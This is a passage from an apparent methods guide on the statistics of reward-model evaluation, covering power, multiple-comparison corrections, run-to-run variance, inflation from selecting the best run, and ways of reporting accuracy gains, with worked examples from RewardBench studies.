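A p-value above 0.05 can mean that two models are equally good or that the test was too small to separate them. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. The measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. Since it varies around the true difference $\delta$, a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time. Raising the chance to 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, for a total of 2.80. Because $\Delta^2$ is tiny next to $d$,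 it can be left out:

$$\delta \approx 2.80\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

The table gives the smallest detectable difference in percentage points.

| Pairs | 4% discordant | 8% discordant | 16% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2,985 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

With 8% discordant pairs, the 2,985 pairs in the first RewardBench are enough to detect a difference of about 1.5 points. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 6,300 pairs. The exact test needs slightly more pairs in each case, especially on small sets.

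Huang and colleagues found that 8% of pairs were discordant for Claude, where both results came from the same judge. Two separately trained models usually disagree more often. If each were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, 32% of pairs would be discordant.

Huang and colleagues also tried a related method on two sets of 100 pairs from JudgeBench, which tests judges on objectively checkable questions, and reported gains of 3.24 and 2.70 points. At 8% discordance, the smallest gain detectable with 100 pairs is about 8 points, so these results add little to the evidence.

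The paired standard error of a headline score follows from the earlier formula for an average over sections, with $d_k-\Delta_k^2$ in place of $p_k(1-p_k)$. If 8% of prompts were discordant in every domain of RewardBench 2, the smallest detectable difference in the final score would be about 2.2 points (treating Ties as a plain proportion). A paired test could reliably detect the 1.1-point gap between the first and fifth models in the benchmark's original table only if the two disagreed on no more than about 2% of prompts, which is unlikely for models from different developers. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash leads Claude Opus 4 by 13.4 points in Precise Instruction Following, so at least 13.4% of the prompts in that domain must be discordant.

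Miller uses the same reasoning to advise that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions, having calculated that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. The correct number is 727. Miller assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the two models' scores correlate at 0.5, so their covariance is 1/24. The variance of the difference is then 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, but the paper uses 1/9. A thousand questions is still a reasonable minimum for detecting 3-point differences, but it is far too few for the one-point gains that many reward model papers report.

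### Why significant results from weak tests are too large

Low power also tends to inflate the estimates that do reach significance. In 2014 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin proposed measuring this inflation with an exaggeration ratio, the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect.

Suppose 1,000 laboratories each compare the same two models on 1,000 fresh pairs. One model is truly 1 point better, and 8% of pairs are discordant. The standard error is 0.89 points, so a measured lead must be at least 1.75 points to be significant. By the normal approximation, about 200 laboratories will get a significant result, and one of those results will favour the wrong model. The significant leads will average 2.2 points, an exaggeration ratio of 2.2. If only these laboratories publish, every published lead will be at least 75% too large, even if every analysis is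 correct.

| Pairs | Power to detect a true 1-point lead | Smallest significant lead | Average significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9% | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 2,985 | 49% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 6,300 | 80% | 0.7 | 1.1 |

On 300 pairs, about one significant result in twenty would favour the worse model.

How much a significant result overstates the gain depends on the true effect, which is unknown. If combining seven orders truly gained 2 points, a test on 300 items with 8% discordance would reach significance 23% of the time, and the significant gains would average 4.1 points. If the true gain were 5 points, significant results would overstate it by less than a tenth. Gelman and Carlin advise taking a plausible effect size from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may already be inflated. For GPT-5.4, the measured gain of 5.33 points is good evidence that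 the method helps on items like these, but the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A 5% false-positive rate applies to a single test. In ten independent tests of models that do not differ, the chance of at least one significant result is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This reduces power; with ten tests, the smallest detectable difference rises by 30%. Holm's method gives the same protection with less loss of power. It compares the smallest of $L$ p-values with $0.05/L$, the next with $0.05/(L-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

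The choice between Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections changes one result in *RewardExplainer* (2026). He, Wu and colleagues trained a model to explain reward models' scores and compared it with two alternatives on five measures, for each of three training runs. They ran 30 paired tests on 300 response pairs and mention no correction. The largest p-value, 0.0034, is above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0017, so that result fails and the other 29 pass. All 30 pass under Holm's method.

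Both methods guard against even one false positive, which is very strict when there are hundreds of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05\,k/L$, and declares the first $k$ significant.

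*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of it to test whether a reward model becomes less confident in the better answer when preference pairs are altered. The alterations are either to the prompts, such as adding typos or an irrelevant web link, or to the answers, such as substituting synonyms or translating them. Confidence is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the better answer. The test measures the drop in confidence for each pair, then randomly flips the signs of these drops many times to see how large an average drop could arise by chance. Applied to right-or-wrong results, this procedure amounts to the sign test.

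With 26 reward models and ten kinds of alteration, the chat questions alone required 260 tests. Zang and colleagues designed a correction that replaces the usual threshold with $0.05\,k/(L\,w_i)$, where $w_i$ is the estimated probability that alteration $i$ has no effect on the model in question. The threshold is therefore looser for tests in a group where many effects look real.

In their results for the chat questions, 107 of the 260 p-values are below 0.05, compared with about 13 expected if no alteration had any effect. Of the 107, 91 are below 0.01. The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would keep at least these 91, because its cutoff for the 91st smallest p-value is $0.05 \times 91/260 = 0.0175$. The choice of correction therefore affects at most 16 results and doesn't change the broad finding that most of these reward models are sensitive to rewording.

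Failing to correct for multiple comparisons matters most when differences are small. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to use information about how strongly annotators preferred an answer. They report about 150 confidence intervals, which they state "are not corrected for multiple comparisons". Seven or eight of these intervals should miss the value they estimate.

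Over 30 training runs, the version that uses agreement among annotators averages 55.6 on RewardBench 2, against 52.6 for standard training. The reported means and standard deviations give this 3.0-point gain a p-value below 0.0001, so it remains significant after any reasonable correction for multiple comparisons. A version based on annotators' own ratings of strength gains 0.6 points, with a p-value of 0.414, which is not significant even without correction. These tests account for variation between training runs on a fixed set of prompts, but not for the choice of prompts.

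There is no agreed rule for which tests belong together. A paper that names one main comparison in advance can reasonably test it at the 5% level, whatever else it reports. If the authors look through a table of 30 comparisons and highlight the wins, all 30 count, including any they leave out of the paper.

### Whether a significant difference is large enough to matter

With enough pairs, almost any difference in accuracy becomes statistically significant. If exactly one of the two models is correct on 8% of pairs, a test on 50,000 pairs can detect a difference of 0.35 percentage points. Even much larger gains in accuracy do not always produce better policies.

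Whether a gain is large enough depends on its use and cost, and a confidence interval for the difference is more helpful than a p-value for judging this. For GPT-5.4 with combined orders, the paired interval is 2.1 to 8.6 points. A developer might decide that 21 calls per item are worth paying for only if they add at least 3 points. The gain is clearly significant, but the interval includes values below 3, so the study has not shown that the method is worth its cost to this developer.

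Zang and colleagues flag a reward model only if the p-value is below the chosen level and the effect size exceeds a margin that the user sets. The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops. The margin is a useful safeguard, but it has two weaknesses. First, only the estimated effect has to exceed it, so the true effect may still be smaller. Second, in the experiment that connects these audits to policy training, Zang and colleagues set the margin at the largest effect that was not significant among the ten reward models. For a fixed number of pairs, the p-value depends almost entirely on the effect size, so a margin chosen this way largely repeats the significance test and does not reflect how much lost confidence would do harm.

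The opposite mistake is to treat a small or non-significant change as proof that nothing changed. He and colleagues retrained three reward models to rely less on superficial features, and conclude that this left their general ability on JudgeBench largely intact. The scores changed by +1.7, −1.3 and −0.4 points, but the paper reports no confidence intervals. JudgeBench's two public sets contain 620 pairs in total. At 8% discordance, even a comparison on all 620 would have a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the true loss for the model that dropped 1.3 points could be as large as 3.5. To show that ability is intact, researchers need to state the largest loss they would accept and check that the confidence interval excludes any larger loss.

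## Choosing the best of many training runs and configurations

Suppose a laboratory trains twenty reward models with the same recipe, changing only the random seed, and scores them all on the same 1,000 preference pairs. The accuracies average 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and the best is 81.9%. The laboratory gives the best checkpoint a new name and reports a 1.9-point gain over the standard recipe. Because the recipe hasn't changed, anyone who repeats the training should expect 80.0%.

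A team that tries twenty learning rates or data mixes and publishes the best score may unintentionally report a chance difference as an improvement, because the twenty variants would get different scores even if none of the changes mattered.

### How much training runs differ by chance

The seed determines the order of the training pairs and the starting values of newly added weights, such as those in the layer that outputs the score. Runs with different seeds produce checkpoints that rank some pairs differently. Run-to-run variation is the spread in true accuracy among checkpoints from one recipe. Collecting more test pairs reduces sampling error but not run-to-run variation.

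The two are independent, so their variances add. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs. If a paper compares one run of recipe A with one run of recipe B on the same pairs, the standard error of the difference between the recipes is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{recipes}} = \sqrt{2\tau^2+\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2}$$

The paired standard error from the previous section covers only the second term. Suppose 8% of the pairs are discordant for any two of the laboratory's twenty checkpoints. The paired standard error is then 0.89 points, and its square, 0.80, is the sampling variance of the difference between two checkpoints' scores. Each checkpoint contributes 0.40. The scores have a total variance of 1.00, which leaves 0.60 for real differences, so $\tau$ is 0.77 points. The standard error for comparing two recipes is 1.41 points. A lead of 1.75 points is enough to conclude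 that one checkpoint is better than another, but the same conclusion about recipes requires 2.8 points, or 2.1 with unlimited test pairs.

Few published results measure how much accuracy varies between training runs, and some that seem relevant measure something else. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to the same correct answer to a question about who created Superman. That matters for training a policy, but it doesn't show how much accuracy varies, because one model can score every answer higher than another does and still rank every pair the same way.

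In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On the two tasks with preference data, summarising Reddit posts and helpful dialogue, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 points. The models differed more in use than these figures suggest. Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of sixteen answers more than half the time.

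Those are small models by current standards, and their test pairs resembled their training pairs. For RewardBench 2, the best public record comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which released 70 of the reward models it trained while developing the benchmark. Ai2's *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2* lists three runs with the same two datasets, learning rate and number of passes over the data (epochs), which scored 72.8, 71.9 and 71.7. Three others with the same settings but only one of those datasets scored 69.4, 67.5 and 65.7. Ai2's *Model Card for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2* lists two matching runs that scored 76.1 and 75.7, and Malik and colleagues list another matching pair, with a different base model, that scored 60.0 and 59.1. Neither card explains how the matching runs differ. The most likely difference is the seed, but an unlisted setting could be involved.

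Kaufmann and colleagues ran the most repeats, with 30 per method. If the p-value of 0.414 for their 0.6-point gain comes from an ordinary comparison of two groups of 30, the runs within each group had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points on RewardBench 2. Each seed also changed the train-test split, so this figure includes the effect of training on different data. With variation this large, comparing one run of each method would give weak evidence even for the method's real 3.0-point gain from annotator agreement, because the standard method would score higher in about 23% of such comparisons.

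Changing only the seed can shift a language model's score by more than the effects being studied. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and built five new training corpora to try to raise its accuracy. They then retrained one configuration with only the seed changed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than every effect they had been interpreting. They describe training variation as roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between runs, 4.4 points, is 2.5 times as large. With only three runs, however, that standard deviation is very uncertain, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

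The low score also has a cause that doesn't apply to scalar reward models. In that run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line used for scoring, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of how to connect several language-model agents, repeated runs differed much less. Even so, one small lead in its main results disappeared over three seeds, with the new method ahead in one, level in one and behind in one.

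| Study | Test | Repeated runs | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Two preference tasks | 25 per task and size | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Ai2, 8B, both datasets | RewardBench 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Ai2, 8B, one dataset | RewardBench 2 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Ai2, 70B | RewardBench 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Malik and colleagues, other 8B base | RewardBench 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | 30 per method | About 2.8 |
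| *PRISM* | Language model benchmarks | 3 per method | Mostly below 0.6, at most 1.9 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Reasoning in Greek | 3 | 4.4 |

Taken together, the ten Ai2 runs in the table give a standard deviation of about 1.2 points (95% interval 0.7 to 2.5). This is close to the 1.1-point standard error of a single RewardBench 2 score, so a confidence interval based only on sampling error leaves out about half the variance relevant to a claim about a training recipe.

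Some of the spread between repeated runs comes from sampling error. If three equally accurate checkpoints disagreed on 8% of the prompts in every domain of RewardBench 2, their final scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. This could account for all the variation in the group that scored 72.8, 71.9 and 71.7. The group that ranges from 69.4 to 65.7 varies too much for sampling error alone to explain, although more than a third of its range comes from Precise Instruction Following, the small and noisy domain.

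Scores can change even without retraining. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports one checkpoint's accuracy on one dataset at different batch sizes (the number of examples processed at once). It was 42.9% at a batch size of one, 47.6% at two and 48.0% at three. Anyone comparing checkpoints needs to hold such settings fixed, or they can also be chosen to give the best score.

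### Why the best score is too high on average

The argument that selection inflates scores has three premises: a team picks the candidate with the highest test score, each test score is the candidate's true accuracy plus an error that averages zero, and the errors differ between candidates.

The winning score is, on average, higher than the winner's true accuracy, unless the errors never change which candidate wins. The candidate with the highest true accuracy has a score that is right on average, because it wasn't chosen for its score. The winning score is at least as high as that candidate's score, so on average it is at least as high as the best true accuracy, which the winner's own true accuracy can't exceed. An individual winner's score can still be too low.

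If the candidates are equally accurate and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the excess depends only on the number of candidates and the standard error. On average, the best of 8 scores is 1.4 standard errors above the truth, the best of 20 is 1.9 above, and the best of 120 is 2.6 above. The first few candidates account for most of the excess, and going from 20 to 120 adds less than one standard error.

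Candidates tested on the same pairs do not have independent errors. Split each error into a part that all candidates share and a part of the candidate's own. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation $\rho$ and each has standard error $s$, the shared part has variance $\rho s^2$ and the candidate's own part has variance $(1-\rho)s^2$. The shared part moves every score equally, so it can't decide who wins, and it averages zero. Only the candidate's own part produces inflation:

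$$\text{expected inflation} = m_K\, s\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Here $m_K$ is the multiplier for $K$ candidates (1.87 for $K = 20$). The correlation $\rho$ can be calculated from the share of discordant pairs, $d$. The difference between two scores has variance $2s^2(1-\rho)$, which equals $d/n$ when the models are equally accurate. Substituting $s^2 = p(1-p)/n$ gives $1-\rho = d/(2p(1-p))$. At 80% accuracy and 8% discordance, $\rho$ is 0.75 and the inflation is half of what independent errors would produce.

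The table gives the expected inflation in percentage points when every candidate is truly 80% accurate and the test set has 1,000 pairs.

| Candidates | Multiplier | 32% discordant (independent errors) | 16% discordant | 8% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 120 | 2.57 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

If a paper compares eight equally good loss functions and highlights the winner, the winner's expected lead over the average of the eight is about one point.

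### How much of a lead survives on fresh data

The inflation figures above assume that all candidates are equally accurate. In a real search, some configurations are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. The size of that part depends on how much the candidates' true accuracies differ relative to the noise in their scores.

Let the candidates' true accuracies have variance $\tau^2$ around their average, and let each score add an error of its own with variance $\nu^2$. The scores then have variance $\tau^2+\nu^2$. The best straight-line prediction of true accuracy from a score has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the score. The errors have nothing to do with true accuracy, so the covariance is just $\tau^2$, and

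$$\text{expected true lead} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\nu^2}\times\text{observed lead}$$

Both leads are relative to the candidates' average. The formula is exact when true accuracies and errors are normally distributed. It also holds for the winner, because winning depends only on the scores and, once the average is known, the other candidates' scores add no information about the winner's true accuracy.

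For the laboratory with twenty seeds, $\tau^2$ is 0.60 and $\nu^2$ is 0.40, so 60% of the winning checkpoint's lead should remain on fresh pairs, where it should beat the average by about 1.1 points. The laboratory could reasonably deploy that checkpoint. But all twenty checkpoints come from the same recipe, so the expected lead after retraining with a new seed is zero. The next table repeats the calculation for other test sizes.

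| Test pairs | Expected lead of the best of twenty | Expected lead on fresh pairs | Expected lead after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0 |

The published lead is largest with the smallest test set, where the real lead is smallest. A large test set almost removes this problem if the claim is that this checkpoint is better on new data, but it doesn't help support a claim that the training recipe is better.

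In a search over settings, the true variance comes from both the settings and the seeds. Only the part due to settings carries over to someone who adopts the recipe. Separating the two requires running at least some settings with more than one seed, which most searches don't do.

The formula needs care when a few configurations do badly, as in Ai2's sweep. Ai2 trained ten reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on both preference datasets combined. The two with the highest learning rate scored 67.2 and 62.1, and the other eight scored between 70.4 and 72.8. The objection holds for the high learning rate, since avoiding it clearly helps. But those two low scores also account for most of the variance among the ten, and using that variance in the formula would give an estimate that about 97% of the winner's lead is real.

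That figure is little help in choosing among the good settings. The top seven runs range from 71.7 to 72.8, and the lowest and highest have identical listed settings. Runs with the other four settings in the group fall in between. The sweep is enough to rule out the high learning rate but not to establish which of the five leading settings is best.

### Selection in RewardBench 2's own results

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with different base models, training data, learning rates and numbers of epochs. For each of eighteen combinations of base model and training data, they report the model that scored highest on RewardBench 2 itself across settings and seeds. They disclose this, and they partly aimed to release strong checkpoints. Their broader analysis uses these models to relate benchmark scores to results in practice, and it doesn't depend on any one selected model's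 score.

The selected scores appear beside those of outside models, whose developers could not have selected on the benchmark because it did not yet exist. Ai2's best 8B model ranks eleventh of 25 in the main results table, with 72.8. The three runs with its settings average 72.1, which would rank fourteenth. The 70B model ranks fifth with 76.1, but would have ranked sixth if Ai2 had instead published the matching run, which scored 75.7.

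Single runs also make it hard to judge individual settings. Malik and colleagues conclude that a second epoch of training sometimes helps, against the common practice of stopping after one. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on the Tulu preference data (270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o), Ai2 reports a score of 68.1 for a two-epoch run and scores of 69.4, 67.5 and 65.7 for the three one-epoch runs at the same learning rate. The second epoch lowered the score by 1.3 points or raised it by 0.6 or 2.4, depending on which one-epoch run is the baseline. With a different base model and the same data, the second epoch raised the score from 60.0 to 63.5, which is better evidence but still a comparison between single runs. The researchers also note that eight of the eighteen best models were trained for two epochs, but that count means little unless we know how many two-epoch runs they tried.

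Their finding on training data is more secure. They report results for five 7B and 8B base models trained on the Tulu data, on 80,000 pairs compiled by the Skywork team, and on both sets combined. The combination did best for all five models, which would rarely happen by chance.

General-purpose language models get a smaller advantage from selection, since their published score is the better of two. One prompt asks for the best of four answers, and the other asks for a separate rating of each. If the two prompts were equally good and their results differed on 8% of items in each domain, taking the better score would add about 0.3 points on average. Scalar reward models have only one score, so they don't get this increase. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash leads the second-placed model, a scalar one, by 0.5 points. But if one prompt suits a model much better, chance rarely affects the choice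 and there is almost no inflation. The researchers report the better score because nobody has settled how best to prompt such judges, and a user could also pick the better prompt.

Whether picking the best run is a mistake depends on what the team claims. Lambert's textbook advises developers to train a reward model with several seeds and keep the best one. This is sound advice for deployment, because the developer will use that checkpoint and about 60% of its lead is real in the example above. The advice doesn't apply to a paper that credits the lead to a new loss function.

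### When one method gets more attempts than another

Selecting the best run biases a comparison unless both sides benefit from it equally. It favors the new method when researchers try many runs and configurations of their own method but take the baseline from a single run or from another paper. If both recipes are equally good and scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs, the best of 20 runs will beat the best of 3 by about one point on average, and a single baseline run by 1.9 points.

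Results vary more between runs in Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment. The best of five standard training runs would beat the average for standard training by 3.3 points, more than their method's real gain. They avoid this problem by comparing averages over 30 runs. They also train the main baseline for three epochs, which gave better results on RewardBench 2 than two, so the reported gain is over the stronger version.

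A poorly tuned baseline can go unnoticed for years. In 2017 Melis, Dyer and Blunsom tuned several language model designs with the same large automated search. The standard LSTM, an older type of neural network, beat newer designs whose published results had been better. The newer designs' apparent progress had come partly from better tuning.

Ai2's sweep also included more runs on some datasets than on others. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model card lists ten runs on the combined data, six on the Tulu data and two on the Skywork data. The published comparison is therefore between the best of ten runs, the best of six and the best of two.

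The rules of public leaderboards can create this inequality. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by the votes of visitors, who compare two anonymous answers at a time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that some companies could test many private variants there and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, the best score would be about two standard errors too high.

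The researchers submitted the same checkpoint twice under different names to show that chance alone can separate entries. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052. A 17-point gap on the Arena's scale is small, corresponding to winning 52.4% of votes, but several other models ranked between the two copies. Meta's variants presumably also differed in quality, so some of any lead would have been real. Votes cast after a release are fresh data, so the inflation fades as they come to outnumber the earlier ones. A reward model's published score on a fixed benchmark isn't corrected this way, because nobody adds new pairs.

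### Separate selection sets, equal searches and complete reporting

The simplest way to remove the inflation from test noise is to pick the winner on one set of pairs and report its accuracy on another. The winner's score on the selection set is still too high, but its score on the test set played no part in the choice. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, apply part of this approach. They trained reward models from 40 base models, saved each one every 20 steps, and chose among the saved versions by accuracy on a validation set. They then scored the chosen version on the first RewardBench. They also tried ten learning rates for every base model, so each had the same number of attempts. They do not state which data they used to choose the learning rate. If they used RewardBench, some inflation remains.

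The study then selects a second time when it compares the best base model in each of three size groups with the usual choice from the Llama 3 family. The relative gains range from 3% to 14%. If each group has about thirteen equally good models and their scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best should beat the usual choice by about 1.7 points on average through chance. On scores around 80, a 14% gain is about 11 points, which is far larger than that, but a 3% gain is only about 2.4 points, and much of it could be luck.

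A separate selection set doesn't rescue a recipe claim. The best of twenty seeds on a selection set is still likely to be a better checkpoint than the recipe usually produces, and a clean test set will confirm that it is. To compare recipes, researchers need to average several runs of each. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models with reinforcement learning, gives the standard formula for the number of runs per recipe:

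$$k = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores between runs and $\Delta$ is the true gain to detect with 80% power. At the 5-point standard deviation in that work, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per recipe and a 2-point gain takes 99. Reward model scores vary less between runs, so detecting the same gain takes fewer runs. At the 1.2-point standard deviation estimated from Ai2's repeated runs, a 1-point gain takes about 23 runs per recipe and a 2-point gain takes about 6. At the 2.8 points implied by Kaufmann and colleagues' results, a 1-point gain would take more than 120.

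Teams usually don't repeat training runs for each recipe because doing so takes too much compute. Malik and colleagues report that an 8B reward model takes 64 GPU hours per epoch, so 23 runs of each of two recipes, at one epoch each, would take about 2,900 GPU hours. Their sweep of 120 models took at least 7,700. A team with enough compute for a sweep of that size could try fewer settings and use the remaining hours to test one recipe properly against another. Teams with less compute may have to limit their claims to the checkpoint they trained.

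Making searches equal takes some judgement, because the same number of runs can still favour one method. A new loss function may need a different range of learning rates from the old one, so a search that covers only the new method's good range is unfair to the old one. Researchers can let readers check for this by stating the ranges and publishing every score, including the failures. Ai2's model cards do this for the released checkpoints, and most of the analysis of its sweep above depends on them.

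With all scores available, readers can also compare methods at the same budget. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of runs. Sort the $B$ scores from lowest to highest as $v_1,\dots,v_B$. If someone picks $n$ of the runs at random, the best one is $v_i$ whenever the other $n-1$ come from the $i-1$ runs below it, so

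$$\text{expected best of } n = \sum_{i=n}^{B} v_i\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}$$

The original proposal allows the same run to be picked twice, which slightly lowers the estimate. In one of their examples, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, a simple logistic regression had the higher expected score for searches of up to ten runs, while a neural network did better in longer searches. A paper that gave only each method's highest score would have hidden that the better method depended on the length of the search.

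Applied to the eighteen runs on Ai2's 8B model card, the formula gives the following.

| Training data | Runs | One run | Best of two | Best of six | Published best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 10 | 70.5 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Skywork | 2 | 68.6 | 70.5 | | 70.5 |
| Tulu | 6 | 67.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.4 |

The combined data scores highest at every budget. With two runs each, its lead over the Skywork data is 1.6 points, down from the published 2.3. Its lead over the Tulu data rises from the published 3.4 points to 3.9, so selection had made that gain look smaller.

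These figures are valid only if the runs were random draws from comparable searches, and they were not. Only the combined data had runs at the highest learning rate, and those were its two failures. Comparing runs with the same settings avoids this problem. At the one learning rate that all three datasets share, with a single epoch, the combined data averages 72.1 over three runs, the Tulu data averages 67.5 over three, and the only Skywork run scored 70.5. The combined data then leads the Tulu data by 4.6 points and the Skywork data again by 1.6, though the lead over Skywork could still be chance because Skywork has only one run.

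## Percentage points, relative percentages and the ceiling set by noisy labels

The same accuracy gain can be reported as very different percentages. If a reward model ranks 60% of preference pairs correctly and its successor ranks 66%, a paper could truthfully report a gain of 6 percentage points, 10%, 15% or 60%, depending on the calculation, which papers do not always specify. Wrong labels in the test set make the gain even harder to interpret, because they shrink it and keep even a perfect model's measured accuracy below 100%.

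### Four ways to state one gain

Let $a$ be the old accuracy, $b$ the new one and $c$ the accuracy of random guessing.

- The absolute gain, $b-a$, is the difference in percentage points.
- The relative gain, $(b-a)/a$, is the growth in the number of correct rankings.
- The error reduction, $(b-a)/(1-a)$, is the net share of the old model's mistakes that disappeared.
- The gain above chance, $(b-a)/(a-c)$, is the growth in the model's lead over random guessing.

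| | 60% to 66%, two answers | 93.8% to 94.3%, two answers | 60% to 66%, four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Absolute gain | 6 points | 0.5 points | 6 points |
| Relative gain | 10% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Error reduction | 15% | 8% | 15% |
| Gain above chance | 60% | 1.1% | 17% |

The absolute gain is the best default. It measures how many more pairs out of 100 the new model gets right, and the standard errors for paired comparisons apply to it directly.

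Relative gains suit quantities that start from zero, such as the number of answers a server produces per second. Pairwise accuracy in effect starts from 50%, so dividing a gain by a baseline accuracy of 60% mostly means dividing it by the accuracy that random guessing would achieve.

Reporting error reduction is fair when mistakes cost money or do harm. A developer who uses a reward model to filter training data may care that wrong rankings fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, a relative drop of 8%. The figure becomes misleading when there are few mistakes to reduce. On 100 pairs, going from 98 correct to 99 halves the errors, though the model ranks only one more pair correctly.

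If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the items and guesses the rest, its gain above chance can be converted into $k$. Its accuracy is $a=k+(1-k)c$, where $c$ is the chance level, so $k=(a-c)/(1-c)$. With two answers, going from 60% to 66% accuracy raises $k$ from 20% to 32%, a relative increase of 60%. With four answers, the same change raises it from 47% to 55%. This makes $k$ useful for comparing benchmarks with different formats. Malik and colleagues chose the four-answer format partly because a lower chance level leaves more room for improvement.

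Some reward models do worse than chance. On the Chat Hard section of the first RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues list Starling-RM-7B-alpha at 45.8%. If accuracy is measured as the margin over the 50% expected by chance, an improvement from 45.8% to 55% would be a relative change of −219%.

### Why a ratio needs its own interval

A relative gain divides one measured accuracy by another, and both contain sampling error. In *Ratios*, a guide to confidence limits for such figures, Franz (2007) warns that a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is noisy and close to zero. Dividing the confidence interval for the absolute gain by the old accuracy ignores the sampling error in that accuracy.

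The standard solution is due to the statistician Edgar Fieller. Like Wilson's interval for a single accuracy, it tries out every possible true value and keeps those that fit the data. If the true ratio of $y$ to $x$ is $R$, then $y-Rx$ should be close to zero. The 95% interval contains every $R$ for which

$$\frac{|y-Rx|}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_y^2-2R\,\text{Cov}(x,y)+R^2\,\text{SE}_x^2}}\le 1.96$$

For a relative gain, $x$ and $y$ are the two accuracies, and for a gain above chance they are those accuracies minus the chance accuracy. The gain is the ratio minus 1. The table shows the results for the rise from 60% to 66%, assuming 16% of pairs are discordant.

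| Pairs | Absolute gain (points) | Relative gain | Gain above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 to 8.5 | 6% to 14% | 30% to 109% |
| 200 | 0.5 to 11.5 | 1% to 20% | 4% to 280% |
| 100 | −1.8 to 13.8 | −3% to 25% | −13% to about 2,400% |

The confidence interval for the relative gain is well behaved because the denominator, an accuracy of 60%, is many standard errors from zero. The old model's lead over chance is only 10 points, about two standard errors on 100 pairs, so "60% more accuracy above chance" is almost uninformative on a set that small. With 92 pairs or fewer, that lead is no longer significant, and the interval for the gain above chance has no upper or lower limit. Franz stresses that this is correct. Any method that always returns a finite interval can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence when the denominator may be zero.

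### A robustness drop cut by half

Ratios cause a different problem when the quantity that shrinks is itself a difference. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the pairs in the first RewardBench in ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding typos. They tested leading reward models on these pairs and also tried to train a more robust one by adding a penalty whenever the model gives an answer and its paraphrase different scores. The abstract reports that this reduces the loss of accuracy "by roughly half" on Chat Hard, where the loss shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7.

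| Section | Original pairs, standard → new | Altered pairs, standard → new | Drop, standard → new |
|---|---|---|---|
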